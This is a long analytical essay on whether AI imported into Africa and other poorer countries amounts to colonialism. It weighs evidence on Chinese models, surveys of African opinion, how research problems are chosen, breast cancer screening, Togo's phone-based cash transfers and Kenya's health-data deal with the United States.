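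Chinese models have spread quickly. Xinhua's *Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization* (2026) cites a New York Times analysis of OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to about 400 models. Chinese models made up roughly half of the use on the platform, up from less than a quarter a year earlier. In *Two Loops*, a paper for an American government commission on China, Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 models that developers have derived from the Qwen family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

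These figures are global. In January, Microsoft estimated that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had between 11% and 14% of the market in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger. Bright Simons of IMANI, a Ghanaian think tank, says in *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* that there is no "scientifically rigorous way" to tell whether DeepSeek is pulling ahead in Africa. The sources also have their own interests, since Xinhua is China's state news agency and Microsoft competes with DeepSeek. The trend is probably real, but DeepSeek's share of the African market is uncertain.

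A Ugandan system called Sunflower shows why this trade is hard to describe as colonial. Its developer, Ernest Mwebaze, is a Ugandan who set the problem himself and compared suppliers before choosing one. Sunflower gives farmers weather forecasts and crop advice in more than 30 local languages. Zhang (2026), in *中国AI模型在非洲市场获青睐* ("Chinese AI models find favour in the African market"), reports that Mwebaze tested American and Chinese models and was surprised to find that Alibaba's handled Ugandan languages better than Meta's and Google's. Alibaba's model also cost less, and he could adapt it with his own data.

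Sunflower gave answers favourable to Beijing about China's political system and avoided some sensitive questions, according to allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026). This supports Birhane's premise that tools carry the values of their makers. But the values were not Western, and China never ruled Uganda. The developers also noticed the problem and could use other models, as they did with a Google model for another project.

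Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. Their makers cannot withdraw a copy that a Kenyan firm has already downloaded. Zhang writes that some African developers compare using an American model to renting a house and using a Chinese one to owning a home. Sentai Simons, a Kenyan entrepreneur, adapted a Chinese model to search about a million legal documents. In a Chinese state newspaper, he estimated that this cost about $25,000 and that an American commercial model such as Claude could have cost more than $1 million. His estimate compares a free download with a paid service. Bright Simons points out that Meta's Llama, an American model, is also a low-cost option.

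A company that owns its model still needs chips, servers and skilled staff to run it, so, as allAfrica notes, it depends instead on the suppliers of hardware and cloud computing. Huawei built a data centre near Nairobi with the help of a Chinese loan, and the centre now provides computing to Kenya's government. Jili finds that Chinese firms lead in building Africa's digital infrastructure, American firms control most of its platforms and software, and African companies such as Safaricom run the phone networks on foreign equipment. John Tanui, a senior official in Kenya's ministry for the digital economy, says African countries want to use the strengths of both China and the United States. Kenya can at least use one supplier's offer to bargain with another, whereas a colonial power usually tried to keep its rivals out.

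The word "colonialism" also fits poorly when Africans do the harm. Nyamnjoh and Timcke cite work by CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups, on African governments that use "smart city" systems to monitor dissent. If the police use a camera to identify a protester, she has a complaint against her own government, wherever it bought the camera. Blaming colonialism may suit that government by drawing attention away from its own role. Nyamnjoh and Timcke also warn against assuming that a state will free its people once it controls the technology.

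Defenders of the colonial account can reply that it explains the buyer's weakness, whoever the seller is. *Data was never free*, an ACTS essay on digital sovereignty, argues that colonial rule stripped Africa of productive capacity and built institutions for extraction that largely still operate. If that is right, a Chinese firm with no colonial past can profit from the weak regulators and shortage of engineers that British or French rule left behind. Colonial powers also governed through local rulers, so harm by a local elite doesn't automatically count against the colonial account.

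The evidence is mixed. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a four-country study of data work, finds that links between French-speaking African countries and French AI producers reproduce an old colonial pattern almost exactly. In other cases it finds more complex processes, with Venezuela, Brazil and Madagascar helping to shape even American AI. Colonial history predicts who works for whom in the French case, but language, wages and present-day politics may predict it as well or better in the others.

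### Poor people in rich countries

If an American company scores poor borrowers in Detroit the same way it scores poor borrowers in Nairobi, colonialism seems unnecessary to explain what happens in Nairobi. Nyamnjoh and Timcke, who cite Birhane's paper as an example of the anti-colonial frame, worry more generally that the frame can become "so totalizing" that it hides the uneven process of bargaining and adapting.

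Some writers openly use the term loosely. An essay in The Republic on technology in Africa uses "techno-colonialism" for both political and economic domination and the subtle spread of Western culture, and its author calls this use "promiscuous". Such a broad meaning may suit an essay, but it would not help a health ministry decide which of two contracts to refuse, since both would probably count as techno-colonialism.

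Mohamed and colleagues deliberately include rich countries. Besides the policing experiment in New Orleans, they describe a New Zealand programme that used predictive algorithms to decide when to intervene in the care of children and initially targeted the Māori, the country's indigenous people. New Zealand is a high-income country, but Britain colonised and settled it, so a colonial explanation is more direct in this case than for many poor countries. Choosing cases by country income group would have excluded this one.

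*Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024) generalises the point, writing that marginalised "Souths" exist inside the Global North. This makes the category hard to limit. The paper quotes the sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos, who includes in the global South everyone sacrificed to capitalism, colonialism and patriarchy. A poor white man in Ohio could belong to a South defined this way, but colonialism would be only one of three possible causes of his trouble, and someone would still have to establish which one was the cause.

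If patients in Mississippi and Ghana are equally unprotected against an untested model, then poverty and weak regulation explain the harm. But if only the American patient can sue or complain to a regulator, colonial history is one possible explanation for the difference.

Mohamed and colleagues anticipated many of these objections. They warn against simple binaries of North and South, a warning that applies to their own model of metropole and periphery, and they call the problem a limitation of decolonial theory. They list other pitfalls, including grand historical narratives of injustice and "speaking for the oppressed". They also recommend bringing in other approaches, such as economic analysis, and doing so would have improved their own Cambridge Analytica example.

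### What Africans say about AI and colonialism

Asking people directly is one way to avoid speaking for them. For *The Case for Globalizing Fairness* (2024), Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues interviewed experts and surveyed the public about AI, health and colonialism in Africa. They say that no earlier work on colonialism and AI had gathered both expert and public opinion.

The researchers used flyers and word of mouth to find experts in machine learning, public health, digital health or policy who had at least five years' experience and did not work for the institution running the study. In video interviews, 28 of them answered a question about whether the history of colonialism affects the use of AI for health in Africa and other former colonies. Sixteen said yes, ten said no and two said maybe.

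For the public survey, a commercial firm recruited 672 people in November 2023 and asked whether they saw any connection between AI and colonialism.

| Answer | Experts (28) | Public (672) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 57% | 9% |
| Maybe | 7% | 36% |
| No | 36% | 55% |

The two columns report answers to different questions. The interviewer asked experts about the effects of history on health care, which is easier to agree with, and could ask them to elaborate. The public got a blunt question about AI in general, with three boxes to tick. Asiedu and colleagues mention the difference in method and add that experts may have read more about algorithmic colonialism. Some of the gap is probably real, but this study cannot show how much.

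The public sample was also far from typical. Everyone had at least a high-school diploma, had heard of AI and could read complex technical English "very well". More than half were under 30, and 60% were men. Asiedu and colleagues acknowledge that this excluded many who would be most marginalised, such as people in rural areas or with little literacy. All the respondents lived in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana or Rwanda. The first four were once under British rule, and Rwanda was under German and then Belgian rule. The survey therefore provides no evidence about opinion in former French or Portuguese colonies such as Senegal or Mozambique.

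South Africans stood out, with 61% seeing a definite or possible connection. The researchers do not give figures for the other four countries, but the totals imply an average of about 41%. South Africans were also the most likely to expect an AI tool to work worse for them. Asiedu and colleagues suggest that the country's racial diversity and recent memory of apartheid may explain this. If so, people may be judging AI more by their experiences in their own country than by what they know about the foreign companies that make it.

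Another result complicates the 55%. Most of the public thought an AI health tool would work as well for them as for anyone else. Yet they expected their country's colonial history to make a tool work worse for them more often than any other characteristic on the researchers' list, which included race, language and income. Some people apparently saw no connection between AI and colonialism in the abstract but saw one when they thought about their own treatment.

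The survey results can be reported differently depending on how the "maybe" answers are treated. The published version of *The Case for Globalizing Fairness* stresses that most of the public saw no direct link between AI and colonialism. An abstract of the paper on Google's website, which gives a sample of 625, says that about 40% associated "an undercurrent of colonialism" with AI. A summary could also report that only one person in eleven was sure of a link.

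Experts who saw an effect described specific mechanisms. One said that colonial rulers in Zambia had favoured a few of the country's 72 ethnic groups, whose regions still have better schooling and take up new technology more easily. Another thought that English-speaking Kenya and Nigeria would adopt AI faster than French-speaking Senegal and Ivory Coast. Several spoke of distrust, including a fear that foreign programmes were meant to collect data.

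Most of the dissenters' objections did not rely on theory. A Kenyan public health expert said colonialism was long ago and "we can make our own decisions now". An Ethiopian said other countries' colonial history had little to do with AI in a country that had never been colonised. A machine learning expert in Ghana blamed leadership and corruption. A Kenyan colleague thought "the colonial term might be a bit too broad" because countries had experienced colonialism so differently.

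Eight of the ten researchers worked at Google, or did when they carried out the study. Google sells AI and is a target of the criticism they studied, so it has an interest in a finding that the public sees no colonialism. There is little sign that this shaped the results. The researchers chose colonialism as their central topic and reported that most of their experts saw its effects, and five of the researchers are of African origin. But an independent team should repeat the survey with a different questionnaire before anyone relies on the 9% figure.

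### What opinion can and cannot show

The claim that imported AI continues colonial power is about who owns the systems, who sets their goals and who earns the money. People can live under such an arrangement without noticing it. A patient in Kumasi, for example, does not see whose server processes her X-ray or what the contract allows. The views of the 55% who saw no link and the 16 experts who saw an effect therefore cannot settle whether the claim is true.

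Opinion is, however, good evidence of whether a word means anything to the people it is supposed to describe, and on these figures most educated, English-speaking respondents do not think of AI as colonialism. Opinion also affects whether tools get used, because even a false suspicion can keep patients away from a useful one. The Kenyan who thought colonialism was long ago also warned that some people might suspect the West of trying "to colonize us using AI" and reject the technology as a result.

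Critics who dismiss the 55% as not understanding their own situation are open to Táíwò's objection. They would need to say what the respondents had overlooked and accept that a better-informed respondent might still disagree.

### "Dependence" and "unequal exchange"

Two plainer terms could describe much of what "colonialism" is used to describe. Dependence means that a country would suffer badly if a foreign supplier left or changed its conditions. Unequal exchange, a term from trade economics, means that one side regularly gives up more labour or resources than it gets back. Showing that the mammogram reader in Ghana creates dependence would require different evidence from showing that it involves unequal exchange.

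| Term | What a critic would have to show | What the term leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | The hospital could not replace the tool without serious loss | How this came about |
| Unequal exchange | Ghana gives more in money, data or labour than it receives | Who decided what the tool looks for |
| Coloniality | The imbalance grew out of colonial rule | Similar imbalances with other causes |
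| Colonialism | The supplier dominates Ghana as a ruler dominates a colony | The freedom Ghana has gained since 1957 |

Plainer terms such as "dependency" have advantages. They apply to Huawei as easily as to Google, and a ministry can act on them by finding a second supplier or asking for a better price. Jili prefers to speak of dependency and still severely criticizes Kenya's position. The term can also take history into account. Mohamed and colleagues describe dependency theory, an older school of thought about development, as tying colonial history to present-day underdevelopment.

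In everyday use, replacing "colonialism" with "dependence" mainly gives up a claim to redress. The ACTS essay presents digital sovereignty as corrective justice, a way of putting right an old wrong. Dependence gives a country a reason to bargain, but a country may be owed something if someone deliberately impoverished it. Even then, it is unclear who should pay. Britain ruled Ghana, but the company that sells the mammogram reader is American, and its founders may have been born long after Ghana's independence.

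The economic terms also barely cover problems of knowledge and race. A hospital could get an excellent price, keep a second supplier in reserve and still use a tool that treats American clinics as the norm. Vumacam's cameras could single out black labourers in Johannesburg even without a foreign supplier. "Coloniality" fits these problems if the critic can trace them to colonial rule. "Dependence" is more accurate for a contract that is simply too expensive or too hard to leave, and it describes a problem that the ministry's lawyers can address in negotiations.

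## Who chooses the problems and does the research

A ministry's lawyers usually negotiate a contract after someone else has decided what the tool will predict. Critics of imported AI think foreign money and staff influence that decision, and that Ghanaian engineers with Ghanaian funding would build different tools. Others can reply that competent engineers anywhere would build much the same tools, and that their nationality mainly affects who gets the jobs.

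### From a funder's call to a target variable

A model can learn to predict only what someone has recorded. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives the example of an employer who wants personable sales staff. No database records who is personable, so the employer may settle for predicting each applicant's sales. Sales would then be the model's target variable (the quantity it predicts) and a proxy for personability (a recorded quantity that stands in for an unrecorded one).

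Drawing on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, Passi and Barocas found that people negotiated the definition of the problem throughout a project and rarely discussed its ethical side explicitly. They also argue that the questions people ask depend partly on the data they happen to have.

A poor proxy is hard to notice later because engineers usually test a model on the same kind of record they trained it on. If the police arrest one group more often for the same crimes, a model that predicts arrests will still score well on a test that counts arrests.

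Suppose a foundation in London invites proposals for AI against women's cancers in Africa, and a team in Accra wins a two-year grant. Finding out why women wait months before seeing a doctor would take most of that time, whereas labelled mammograms are free to download and reviewers can easily compare the team's score with earlier ones. So the team trains a model to detect cancer in mammograms. Each step is reasonable, but nobody decided that this model is what Ghanaian women most need.

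The evidence for the first step, that funders influence the choice of topic, is mostly expert opinion, such as the warning by Asiedu and colleagues that researchers define problems to suit outside funders. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised Indian communities. One, a computer scientist, complained that AI in India favoured "rich people problems like cardiac disease and cancer" over tuberculosis. Several blamed this kind of preference on easier data and better revenue. But the South African comparison covered 12 commercial products for detecting tuberculosis, so a disease of poor people can apparently attract developers if X-rays are plentiful and screening programmes will pay.

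The evidence is better on the step from the dataset to the research. MIMIC is a free database of intensive care records from one hospital in Boston. *The Power of Open Health Data* (Gorijavolu, Armengol de la Hoz and colleagues, 2026) examined the papers that cite it and three other health databases.

| Database | Patients | First authors in LMICs | Last authors in LMICs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | One Boston hospital | 43.8% | 41.5% |
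| UK Biobank | British volunteers | 29.4% | 26.7% |
| OpenSAFELY | English primary care | 22.0% | 21.9% |
| All of Us | American volunteers | 4.1% | 3.0% |

A paper's first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is usually the senior researcher. Judged by first and last authorship, people in LMICs lead a large share of the research on the MIMIC database, but its patients are mostly insured city-dwellers in Boston. The database is easy to use because researchers need only an online course and a personal computer. Computer science is the main field of the papers that cite it, which suggests that many authors use it to compare methods without a particular clinic in mind.

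The figures have limits. China counts as an LMIC and may account for many of these authors, and a paper can cite a database without using it. Several of the researchers also work at the Boston hospital or at MIT, where a laboratory has long been involved with MIMIC. Even so, the result suggests that changing who does the research is not enough, since researchers in poorer countries can lead the work and still study the patients whose records are easiest to get.

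The people who review papers may also affect which tasks researchers think are worth attempting. *How international are international computing conferences?* (2026) compares review committees at computer systems conferences with the researchers whose papers they accepted. Between 2020 and 2024, North Americans had a larger share of committee seats than of accepted papers at nearly all the conferences. At four of them, Asia's share of seats was 10 to 13 percentage points below its share of papers. These conferences do not specialise in AI, and the comparison does not show that reviewers prefer problems from their own countries.

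### Mammograms and late-stage breast cancer

Breast cancer in sub-Saharan Africa is a good test of whether the choice of problem matters, because doctors know fairly well why so many patients die, and a better system for reading mammograms would address few of the reasons. *Improving early detection of breast cancer in sub-Saharan Africa* (Black and Richmond, 2019) reports that fewer than 40% of patients there survive five years, compared with 86% in the United States.

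| Obstacle | Extent | Would a better mammogram reader help? |
|---|---|---|
| Late diagnosis | Up to 80% of patients have advanced disease, compared with 15% in rich countries | Only if women have mammograms before they notice symptoms |
| Younger patients | About 70% are 50 or younger | Not much, because mammography works less well in denser breast tissue |
| Few mammograms | In community surveys, at most 7.8% of women had ever had one | No |
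| Scarce treatment | Radiotherapy centres meet an estimated 18% of the need | No |

In a survey of nurses in Lagos, who probably have better access to mammograms than most women, 7.8% had ever had one. If the same share of 1,000 women who will develop breast cancer had a mammogram at some point, even a perfect reader could find cancer in at most 78 of them. The number would probably be lower, since some would have the mammogram years before the cancer appeared.

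Black and Richmond prefer clinical downstaging, which aims to diagnose women sooner after they notice a lump or another symptom. Health workers learn to examine breasts, the public learns the early signs, and clinics improve referrals. After such a programme in Malaysia, the share of patients with late-stage disease fell from 60% to 35% over four years. Malaysia is richer than most of Africa, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. Still, the possible gain is much larger than a mammogram reader could achieve at present screening rates.

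Black and Richmond's review supports Birhane's objection to mammography but is less positive about breast self-examination, which Birhane presents as one of the better alternatives. Two large trials, in Shanghai and Russia, found that teaching women to examine themselves had no benefit and led to twice as many biopsies of harmless lumps. Black and Richmond think self-examination may still raise awareness in places where most women seek care late. They are more hopeful about examination by a trained health worker. In a Ghanaian analysis, such an examination every two years combined with treatment cost about a tenth as much as mammography for each year of healthy life gained.

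Newer work mostly agrees. *Breast cancer screening in sub-Saharan Africa*, a systematic review from 2022, also reports that about 80% of diagnoses are late, and notes that mammography has not proved cost-effective where resources are limited. Rwanda has added breast examinations to a cervical cancer screening programme. According to *Including breast examinations in a cervical cancer screening programme, Rwanda*, such examinations lead to earlier diagnosis and may reduce deaths among women over 50. The benefit is uncertain for younger women, who make up most of the region's patients.

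AI could make mammography more practical by doing the work of scarce radiologists, as supporters of access could reply, but a clinic would still need a mammography machine, a technician, a pathology laboratory and somewhere to send patients for treatment. Some city hospitals have all of these. At two hospitals in Cape Town, 42% of patients had advanced disease, compared with 98% at a centre in Tanzania, so software that reads mammograms might be a sensible purchase in Cape Town but a waste of money at the Tanzanian centre.

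A model could also address late diagnosis directly, by helping a nurse decide which lumps need a biopsy or by predicting which women will not return for their results. To train it, someone would have to find out what happened to the women who never came back, which is much harder than downloading labelled mammograms.

### Phone records and cash transfers in Togo

Togo's own government chose the problem addressed by Novissi, an emergency programme that paid people through their mobile phones during the COVID-19 pandemic. It began in April 2020 with informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé. Later that year, the government decided to reach the rural poor by paying people in the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units, with priority for the poorest people there. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, paid for the rural transfers.

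Togo had no register of household incomes, and its last census dated from 2011. Researchers at universities in the United States and Germany proposed using phone records and satellite images instead. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers used wealth estimates based on satellite images to find the poorest cantons, then trained a model to rank people in those cantons by how they used their phones.

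To train the phone model, the researchers needed to know how poor some phone users were. The best measure was consumption, the value of what a household uses each day, but a phone survey could not collect this. Togo's statistics institute instead asked 8,915 people simpler questions, and the researchers combined the answers in a proxy means test, a formula that estimates consumption from facts such as what a household owns. The formula captured about 48% of the variation in consumption. The researchers trained the phone model to predict the formula's result, so even a model that did this perfectly would have missed about half of the variation in consumption.

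The programme had enough money for 29% of people in the eligible areas. The table shows how well each method would have found the 29% of phone users whom the formula ranked as poorest.

| Method | AUROC | Share of the poorest 29% missed |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 0.70 | 53% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 0.64 | 61% |
| The poorest occupations | 0.61 | 59% |
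| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 0.59 | 67% |
| People who spend least on their phones | 0.57 | 68% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 70% |
| Informal occupations, as in Lomé | 0.45 | 78% |

The model was the best of the available methods, though it missed more than half of the people it was meant to find. Its advantage depended on fresh data. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, accuracy fell by nearly as much as the model had gained over choosing people by place. In a simulation of a national programme, paying agricultural workers missed 48% of the poor, while the phone model missed 50%. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) found that the accuracy of such models varied between Togo's regions.

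### Who did not get the money

The model caused only part of the exclusion. People also had to hear about the programme, register, have a voter card and a SIM card, and have used a phone recently. In a survey from 2018 and 2019, 71% of rural men and 33% of rural women owned a phone. Aiken and colleagues estimate that about 40% of voters in the eligible areas tried to register, and that 72% of those succeeded, after an average of four attempts.

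By a rough calculation from these figures, about 29 of every 100 poor voters would have registered if poor people registered at the same rate as others. The phone model would have picked about 14 of those 29, compared with about 11 if the government had chosen by prefecture. Doubling registration would have reached far more people than using the phone model instead of choosing by prefecture, although it would also have required a larger budget.

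Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, and they found no large differences by ethnicity, religion or age. Choosing people by where they lived produced the largest disparities. But the check covered only households with an active phone, so it could not detect unfairness to women without one.

The foreign researchers are not to blame for this gap, because the government had made registration and payment entirely digital before the rural expansion, to limit face-to-face contact during the pandemic. The researchers then studied how to rank the people whom a phone-based programme could pay, which is a narrower question than how to reach the rural poor.

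### The dispute over Novissi

J-PAL, a network of economists that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, argues for the method in *Using machine learning and mobile phone data*. It reports that the system helped enrol more than 138,500 people, and that recipients had better food security and mental health. Surveying a household often costs $10 to $50, whereas scoring another phone user costs almost nothing once the model exists. In a 2025 pilot in Mzuzu, Malawi, a similar approach cut the time to deliver aid from nine months to three and a half and reduced operating costs by 40%.

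J-PAL helped pay for the Togo work, and its affiliates carried it out. The improvements in food and mental health are also evidence for giving people cash, which Togo could have done with a simpler way of choosing recipients. The stronger argument for machine learning is speed. A household survey would have been more accurate, but Togo could not have finished one while people were going hungry.

Mussgnug and Leonelli, in *A critical framing of data for development*, object that phone companies handed over sensitive records without their customers' informed consent. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Emergency Cash Transfers*, everyone surveyed agreed to take part, and the phone records came from the operators. The people surveyed were a small fraction of those the model scored, so their consent does not answer the objection. Mussgnug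 and Leonelli also worry that governments or companies could later use the same methods for surveillance or marketing.

They also object to the choice of problem. Targeting rations aid, and work on a better ranking can distract from the question of why there is so little to distribute. The rural programme had $4 million for 154,238 registrants, or about $26 each. Aiken and colleagues calculate that larger payments to the poorest would do more good than payments of that size to everyone. That is a good reason to target aid when the budget is fixed, but people also decided how large the budget would be.

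J-PAL describes later research in four countries in which phone records were better at estimating long-term wealth than food security or mental health. A model that uses phone records can therefore find people who have been poor for years more easily than people whom a lockdown has suddenly left without food. The target matched the government's request to find the poorest, but in another emergency it could send aid to the wrong people.

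Villagers had different concerns from the experts. Kahn, Pere and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, asked 32 people in rural Togo about the use of phone records. The villagers worried mainly about shame, jealousy and their own autonomy, and less about surveillance by distant organisations. The study suggests that critics, like engineers, can choose the wrong problem if they do not ask the people affected. It does not show that surveillance is harmless, because two of the researchers had helped design the Novissi model and many people they interviewed in an early round did not know what phone records contain.

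### Race, caste and other fairness categories

Researchers test a model for fairness by comparing its errors between groups, and they have to choose the groups first. Most of the early work used race and gender, and took some of its definitions from American discrimination law. Sambasivan and colleagues looked at 138 papers from the field's main conference in 2019 and 2020. Only one, a study of predictive policing in New Delhi, dealt in depth with a non-Western setting.

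American racial categories reflect slavery and its aftermath. Asiedu and colleagues write that about 80% of Africans are black by these categories, but that most identify by nationality or ethnicity, and health surveys there do not usually ask about race. In most of Ghana, a comparison by race would put nearly every patient in one group. Suppose a tool that transcribes patients' speech makes mistakes with 5% of 800 Twi speakers and 30% of 200 speakers of a smaller language. A check by race would show a 10% error rate for black patients, or 100 out of 1,000, but not the difference between the two language groups.

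The clues that reveal people's social categories in America do not work the same way in India. An American postcode often indicates race because of segregation, whereas many Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses. Clues also vary within India. One interviewee told Sambasivan and colleagues that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but a sign of wealth in a village.

| Attribute | Africa (Asiedu and colleagues) | India (Sambasivan and colleagues) |
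|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | More than 3,000 groups, with unequal access to care | People from the north-east face abuse and less accurate face recognition |
| Caste | Not on the list | Surname, occupation or neighbourhood can reveal it |
| Religion | Affects access to care and use of it | Name, clothing or spending on meat can reveal it |
| Language | More than 2,000 languages | Only about 10% of people understand English, which many systems use |
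| Skin tone | Optical sensors work less well on darker skin | A weaker guide to social group than in the West |
| Colonial history and national income | Proposed, to compare countries | Not on the list |

Both lists also include gender, disability, sexual orientation and forms of economic disadvantage. Colonial history is the most unusual entry. Everyone in Ghana lives in a former British colony, so researchers cannot use this attribute to check whether a Ghanaian hospital's model treats two of its patients differently. It could help them compare a model's performance in Ghana and Senegal if they also account for language and income.

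Sambasivan and colleagues think Indian ideas of justice could change the definition of fairness as well as the groups compared. India's constitution provides for reservations, which are quotas for groups such as Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy. A common American test checks whether a model identifies qualified people at the same rate in each group. A test based on reservations might instead check whether a group received its guaranteed share of places, and a hiring model could pass either test while failing the other.

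Researchers cannot always use better categories. The Indian experts said that the authorities often did not release data broken down by social group. Asiedu and colleagues note that 32 African countries criminalise homosexuality, so a hospital that recorded patients' sexual orientation to check for unfairness could endanger them.

Foreign researchers can choose locally relevant categories, as the Novissi team did when it checked for differences by ethnicity and religion. Both lists also come largely from researchers at Google. Three of the five who wrote the Indian paper are Indian, and all five say they come from privileged classes or castes. Knowing a country clearly helped these researchers, but they did not have to work for a local institution to use that knowledge.

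### Authors, grants and emigration

Recent counts of authors show that few people in poorer countries do AI research, at least outside China and India. In research on AI bias, *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts 1,145 authors in the United States, 241 in China, 183 in the United Kingdom and 64 in India. Africa and Latin America contributed very little. Research on AI fairness is therefore about as concentrated in a few countries as AI development is.

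*NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026) breaks down researchers on 15 language technology topics by where they work. Africa's share was 2% for bias and for speech recognition and zero for the other 13 topics, while South America's was zero for all 15. Every share is a multiple of 2%, which suggests a sample of about 50 people per topic. If so, about two of the roughly 750 researchers sampled worked in Africa. A larger sample would find more, but hardly enough to match Africa's share of the world's population, which is nearly a fifth.

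Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues (2025), in *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, examined authors at the three leading machine learning conferences from 2006 to 2025. They conclude that LMICs are clearly under-represented and that the imbalance has grown in recent years. Authorship in global health research outside AI is similarly imbalanced. *Towards inclusive authorship*, a 2025 study of reviews, essays and opinion articles in PLOS Global Public Health, finds that 69% of authors and 76% of first authors worked in high-income countries.

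There is much less evidence on grants. In Think Global Health's *Using AI to Decolonize Health Care in Africa*, Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University writes that big funders such as Wellcome and USAID gave grants mainly to institutions in their own or other rich countries, but she gives no figures. A count of grants would also have to track money that the first recipient passes on, because a university in Boston may give part of its grant to a partner in Kampala while keeping control of the research question.

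Emigration is even harder to measure, partly because counts of authors use the employer's address. A Ghanaian who moves to a laboratory in California is counted as an American author. The counts show fairly well where institutions are, but they understate how many people from poorer countries do AI research.

Companies have opened laboratories abroad without moving most of the work there. *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (2021) cites a 2020 count of 62 AI laboratories belonging to Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Of these, 68% were outside the United States, but 68% of the staff were inside it. Four laboratories were in Africa and none in South America. The head of Google's laboratory in Accra was originally from Senegal and had come from Facebook in California, an example of how emigration can later bring experience back to the region. The count is six years old, so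 it is weak evidence about hiring today.

### Whether different teams choose different problems

*Whose fairness?* comes closest to linking researchers to the problems they choose. It sorts papers on AI bias into five broad fields and compares the mix across 11 countries. The mix differed between countries by more than chance would explain, which suggests that where researchers work is related to what they study. The link was weak to moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.231 on a scale from 0 (no connection) to 1 (a perfect one).

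The reason could be their background, or the grants, data or employers available to them. The fields are too broad to show whether an Indian team would choose a different target variable from an American team working on the same disease. The comparison also does not measure whether any of the resulting models worked better for patients.

Some local researchers have started from problems near them. A team at Makerere University in Uganda built AirQo, which measures air pollution partly with sensors on Kampala's motorcycle taxis. In Tanzania, researchers took advice from the intended users when they built BakiShule, which warns teachers and parents when a pupil may drop out of school. Nsoesie connects both projects with Data Science Africa, a network whose supporters include the chip designer Arm and Google's DeepMind. Research backed by foreign money can therefore still address problems chosen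 locally. But Nsoesie picked these projects because she admires them, so they don't show how often local teams do better.

Local engineers may also be far removed from the people who will use their tools. Nearly everyone Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed said this of AI developers in India, and several described these developers as mostly men from privileged castes. Some lending apps in India judged borrowers by whether they phoned their parents daily, had more than 58 contacts or played car-racing games. The experts thought that such models were designed for a middle-class male customer, even though studies of small loans find that women repay reliably. Local engineers could make this mistake as easily as foreign ones.

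The evidence is therefore stronger for the influence of available data and money than for the influence of nationality. A funder could separate these causes by giving one group of African teams a fixed topic and a ready-made dataset, and giving another group the same amount of money to choose a topic and collect their own data. Health officials who did not know which teams had chosen their own topics could then judge how well each project matched the main causes of illness and death in its country.

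## Who controls the data, computing power and income

A team that collects its own data still has to decide who may reuse it, find computers to train a model on, and earn enough to keep the model running. Critics of imported AI think poorer countries lose value at each of these points, through records, fees and cheap labour. Supporters say these countries get medicine, credit and jobs in return. The largest recent exchange of this kind involves health data and began when the United States changed how it gives aid.

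### Health aid in exchange for data

After closing USAID in 2025, the Trump administration began negotiating health aid separately with each government. Think Global Health's *Tracking the America First Bilateral Health Agreements* counts 36 countries, most of them African, that had signed agreements by November 19, 2026. The deals with published figures are worth at least $26.7 billion, about 40% of it from the recipient governments. American negotiators have also sought access to national health data and to samples of dangerous germs. Public Citizen's *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements*, a list kept by an American advocacy group, links to the text of only one data-sharing agreement, Kenya's.

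Kenya was the first African country to sign, on December 4, 2025. Its *Cooperation Framework* (2025) with the United States describes how the data would move. Staff enter a patient's visit in TaifaCare, the record system that Kenya is installing in public clinics and hospitals. An exchange connects TaifaCare to the country's other health systems, and the data go into national and county data banks. Software can then compute totals from many visits, such as the number of new HIV diagnoses in a district.

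The separate data-sharing agreement would let Americans see the results. The two governments promised to list the systems covered, the authorised users and the reports each system would provide, according to African Business' *US aid-for-data deals meet African resistance* (2026). People Daily's *Kenya and United States sign 7 year data sharing agreement* reports that Kenya would supply logins "where appropriate". Access would last seven years, two years longer than the aid. Ouma Oluga, a senior official in Kenya's health ministry, said in The Standard's *Kenya to share only aggregate health data with U.S. under Sh323bn deal* that auditors need the extra time.

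Patients have little say in this. Kenyan law allows health data to leave the country if there are adequate safeguards or the patient consents, so someone who agrees to an HIV test may never learn that a foreign government can see figures based on it. Mwinsa, Ferguson and Griffiths (2026), in *Data-Driven HIV Humanitarianism, Data Colonialism, and Data Ethics*, argue that consent to one use does not cover the next. They cite a Nigerian who ordered food through the company Jumia, which passed his details to Domino's Pizza, which then sent him 16 advertising messages. A court in Abuja awarded him three million naira in 2025. A patient whose HIV drugs depend on foreign aid is in a weaker position than he was, because she cannot easily switch to another provider.

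Phone records can leave by another route, as in Togo's cash programme, where the network operators passed them to foreign researchers.

### What totals can reveal

Kenya's government and the US embassy both stress that the agreement covers aggregated data, meaning totals without names. Totals protect people well when the numbers are large. But if a village clinic's report shows 41 people on HIV treatment on Monday and 42 on Tuesday, anyone who knows who Tuesday's only new patient was can tell that she has HIV. Statisticians prevent this by hiding small numbers, combining clinics' figures and delaying reports, but a live login removes the delay.

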